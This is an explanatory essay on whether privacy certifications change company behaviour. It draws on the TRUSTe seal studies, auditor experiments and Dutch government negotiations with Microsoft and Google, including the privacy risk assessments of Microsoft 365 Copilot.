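### Do certified companies behave differently?

Early evidence on privacy seals was discouraging. In the 2000s, websites could display a badge from TRUSTe, a company that certified privacy policies. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), the economist Benjamin Edelman compared sites with and without the badge, using the results of automated tests for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Sites with the badge were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it.

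Edelman's explanation is that dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe checked too little to keep them out, so TRUSTe's badge need not have made any site behave worse. Sites with a badge from BBBOnLine, a stricter programme, did not show the same pattern. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped promised annual re-checks in more than 1,000 cases, and the company paid $200,000 to settle.

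A certificate can also seem more effective than it is because careful companies are more likely to seek one. Suppose certified companies delete 90% of the records they should, and other companies delete 70%. If the certified companies deleted 85% before they applied, while the others deleted 65%, both groups improved by five points. In that case the certificate had no effect, and the whole 20-point gap reflects which companies chose to apply.

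Researchers have come closer to separating the two in environmental regulation, where they can measure the outcome. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied over 3,000 American industrial facilities in *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005). Facilities certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, cut their air pollution more than the others, even after the researchers adjusted for each facility's record and its decision to get certified. Like ISO/IEC 27701, ISO 14001 mostly regulates procedure, so the result is some reason to think procedures can change what a company physically does. But the American government already required these facilities to report their emissions, and AI developers report nothing similar about personal data.

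*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were often higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and re-checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers also choose and pay their own certification bodies. Accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers, which should limit abuse, but the experiment is a good reason not to treat a clean audit as an independent measurement.

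The GDPR has its own certification scheme, under Articles 42 and 43, and an ISO/IEC 27701 certificate does not count as one. In 2022 the EDPB approved Europrivacy, the first seal valid across the EU. A GDPR certificate lasts for up to three years and covers particular processing operations, so it relates more directly to how a company handles data than ISO/IEC 27701, which certifies a management system. It does not change the company's legal duties, though an authority must consider it when setting a fine. GDPR certificates are still uncommon, and the first companies to get one are likely to be unusually careful, so a simple comparison with other companies would overstate the effect of certification.

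### The Dutch government's contract with Microsoft

Large customers can ask for more than a certificate. The Dutch central government negotiates with Microsoft, Google and Amazon through a single office, SLM Rijk, and has hired Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy, to write impact assessments of their products. The GDPR requires the organisation that uses the software to assess high-risk processing. The Dutch government uses this duty to bargain with vendors, because if an assessment finds a high risk that only the vendor can remove, the government has a legal reason not to use the product.

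The first target was Microsoft's office software, used at 300,000 government workplaces. An assessment identified eight privacy risks in Microsoft's collection of diagnostic data, which record how people use a program. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) reports that a May 2019 contract cut the purposes for which Microsoft could use the data from eight to three: providing and improving the service, keeping it up to date and keeping it secure. Microsoft also agreed not to use the data for profiling, market research or advertising, and gave the government the right to audit it.

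Microsoft also changed the software so that administrators could choose how much diagnostic data the installed version of Office sent, and users could view what it had collected. Privacy Company then examined the data Office sent and found no file contents, usernames or email addresses, although some messages still included the exact number of words and pictures in a document. It also found little difference between the two lowest settings, even though Microsoft had said the lowest would stop Office from sending data about the use of the installed software.

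Other products lagged behind. At least three of Microsoft's iPhone apps were sending usage data to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour, and users had no way of knowing. The government advised its staff to avoid the mobile apps and the browser version of Office until Microsoft fixed such problems.

In November 2019 Microsoft announced in *Introducing more privacy transparency for our commercial cloud customers* that it would offer the contract changes to business and public customers everywhere. Microsoft credited the Dutch ministry by name, which is unusually direct evidence of what caused the change. The new terms spread less automatically than the announcement suggested. Privacy Company's *Microsoft improves privacy terms for Office for all organisations* notes that new customers would get them automatically, but most organisations already had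 a contract and would have to negotiate an amendment.

### Google in Dutch schools

In 2021, just over half of Dutch primary schools used Google Workspace for Education. An assessment for two universities had found ten high risks, and a first round of talks with Google resolved only two of them. SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes, then asked the Dutch data protection authority for advice, together with its counterpart for schools. On 31 May the authority advised them to stop using Workspace before the new school year if the problems remained.

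That summer, Google agreed to use diagnostic data for three fixed purposes instead of 17 that it could change, and to build a tool for comparing its documentation with the data it stored, according to Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021). The deal did not cover YouTube and several other services or, for the time being, the Chrome browser. Google's terms still allowed it to use data from these for 33 broad commercial purposes, and schools had to block or restrict the services themselves.

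The buyers could not get Google to address most of the risks until the regulator issued its warning, so their purchasing power alone doesn't explain the result. The regulator got a detailed agreement within about ten weeks without opening a case that Google could appeal.

SLM Rijk negotiated a parallel agreement for government offices and had it checked. In June 2023, Privacy Company concluded that Google had removed the high risks or reduced them to low ones. *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise* (Nas and Terra, 2024) describes five new practices that Privacy Company's researchers found during the check and that could have created high risks. One was Smart Compose, which uses machine learning to suggest text as people type. Google's documentation suggested that such features were off by default in Europe, but a test user saw a screen inviting them to continue with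 the features, and a second question when they declined. Google then confirmed that the features fell under the negotiated terms. A contract signed in 2021 had not mentioned them, and the researchers found them only by testing again.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot, an AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs, can draw on any document or email its user is allowed to open. On 18 December 2024, SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) stated that government bodies could not yet use Copilot lawfully, because the assessment had found four high risks and Microsoft had made no concrete commitments to reduce them. Small, controlled pilots could continue. SLM Rijk also began a wider assessment of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights, but suspended it because the method did not suit a general-purpose AI system.

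Microsoft responded with a letter of commitments, reproduced in Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA*, and set itself a deadline of 4 April 2025. The last column gives the ratings from Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025).

| High risk in December 2024 | What Microsoft committed to | Rating in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete personal data in answers | Discuss an industry standard; look for ways customers could test accuracy | Medium |
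| Long storage of diagnostic data | Keep it for at most 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs | Medium |
| Incomplete answers when people ask for their data | Review the format; write a reading guide | Low |
| Unclear information on the data Microsoft collects to run the service | Describe the categories, purposes and storage periods in more detail | Low |

Most of the commitments concern documents and discussions. The storage limit Microsoft adopted does affect data, but the assessors still considered 18 months excessive. Accuracy, which depends most on the model, has been the hardest to improve. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes a test in which Copilot listed five scientific papers with different titles, all citing the same article from the test files. The low ratings also depend on each university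 taking its own precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to web search.

SURF had advised its members not to use Copilot, but now told them to use it cautiously. The assessors reassessed Copilot in May 2026. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), which gives Microsoft's account of the result, reports that the same two medium risks remain. Microsoft disputes both, arguing that Copilot meets the GDPR's accuracy principle because users are supposed to review its answers, and that keeping data for 18 months is no longer than necessary.

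Copilot passed its ISO/IEC 42001 audits during the same period. It was first certified in March 2025, before the Dutch revised their four high ratings. Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues* reports that the 2026 review found no non-conformities and suggested no improvements. In de Ranitz's *Microsoft Update*, Microsoft cited the certificate in its answer to the Dutch concern about accuracy.

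The two results are compatible because the certification audit examined whether Microsoft had a sound system for managing AI risks, while the Dutch assessors examined what the product did with people's data. According to Microsoft, its auditor, EY, confirmed that the company's telemetry (diagnostic data) allowed a rapid response to anomalies. Privacy Company intercepted this telemetry and, according to PPC Land, counted 208 types of event in it. An auditor of risk management sees plentiful telemetry as a strength, but a privacy assessor wants to know why Microsoft needs to keep it for a year and a half. A customer who relied on the certificate would not have learned about the Dutch objections.

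### Engineers, buyers and paperwork

Standards have a practical advantage over statutes inside a company. Article 25 of the GDPR requires developers to build in data protection but leaves engineers to work out how. Each control in a standard has an owner, a due date and evidence that somebody will ask to see. This is closer to the clear rules that some developers wanted in Klymenko and colleagues' interviews. A missing certificate can also hold up a current sale, whereas a fine may come years later, if at all.

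One objection to privacy standards is that companies will produce evidence for auditors without changing how they handle personal data. Companies earn certification for what an auditor can inspect, and policies and logs are easier to inspect than a model. A company also chooses what the certificate covers, so it can include the product whose customers demand certification and leave out riskier processing. OpenAI's and Google's privacy certificates fit that description, although a simpler explanation is that business customers wanted assurance about their own data and got it.

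Impact assessments can become paperwork too. Microsoft offers public bodies a template for assessing Copilot, *Build your own M365 Copilot DPIA* (2025). It broadly follows the Irish regulator's sample form, and a small town council with no technical staff may do better with it than starting from scratch. But this means Microsoft has drafted the assessment of its own product, and a council that fills in the gaps will not discover anything Microsoft left out.

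The Dutch assessors added testing. They ran the software, recorded its traffic, compared the results with the vendor's description and came back later to check. They also publish their reports, so a university in another country can use the findings without paying for the work. According to *Balancing big tech demands, community & values* (Meulenkamp and Kappetijn, 2025), the SURF team that worked on Copilot had ten employees, while Microsoft had 221,000. The team could negotiate because it represented a whole country's universities, whereas a single school would have had to accept the standard terms.

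However, buyers negotiate for their own people. The Dutch won limits on what Microsoft and Google do with data about civil servants, teachers and pupils, but none of the four high risks identified in Copilot concerned the text used to train the underlying model. A government could set purchase conditions about that text too, for example that the vendor show how it filtered health information out of its web data. It would then be negotiating for people who are not its employees, about a dataset it can't inspect, and would have to be willing to go without the product if the vendor refused.
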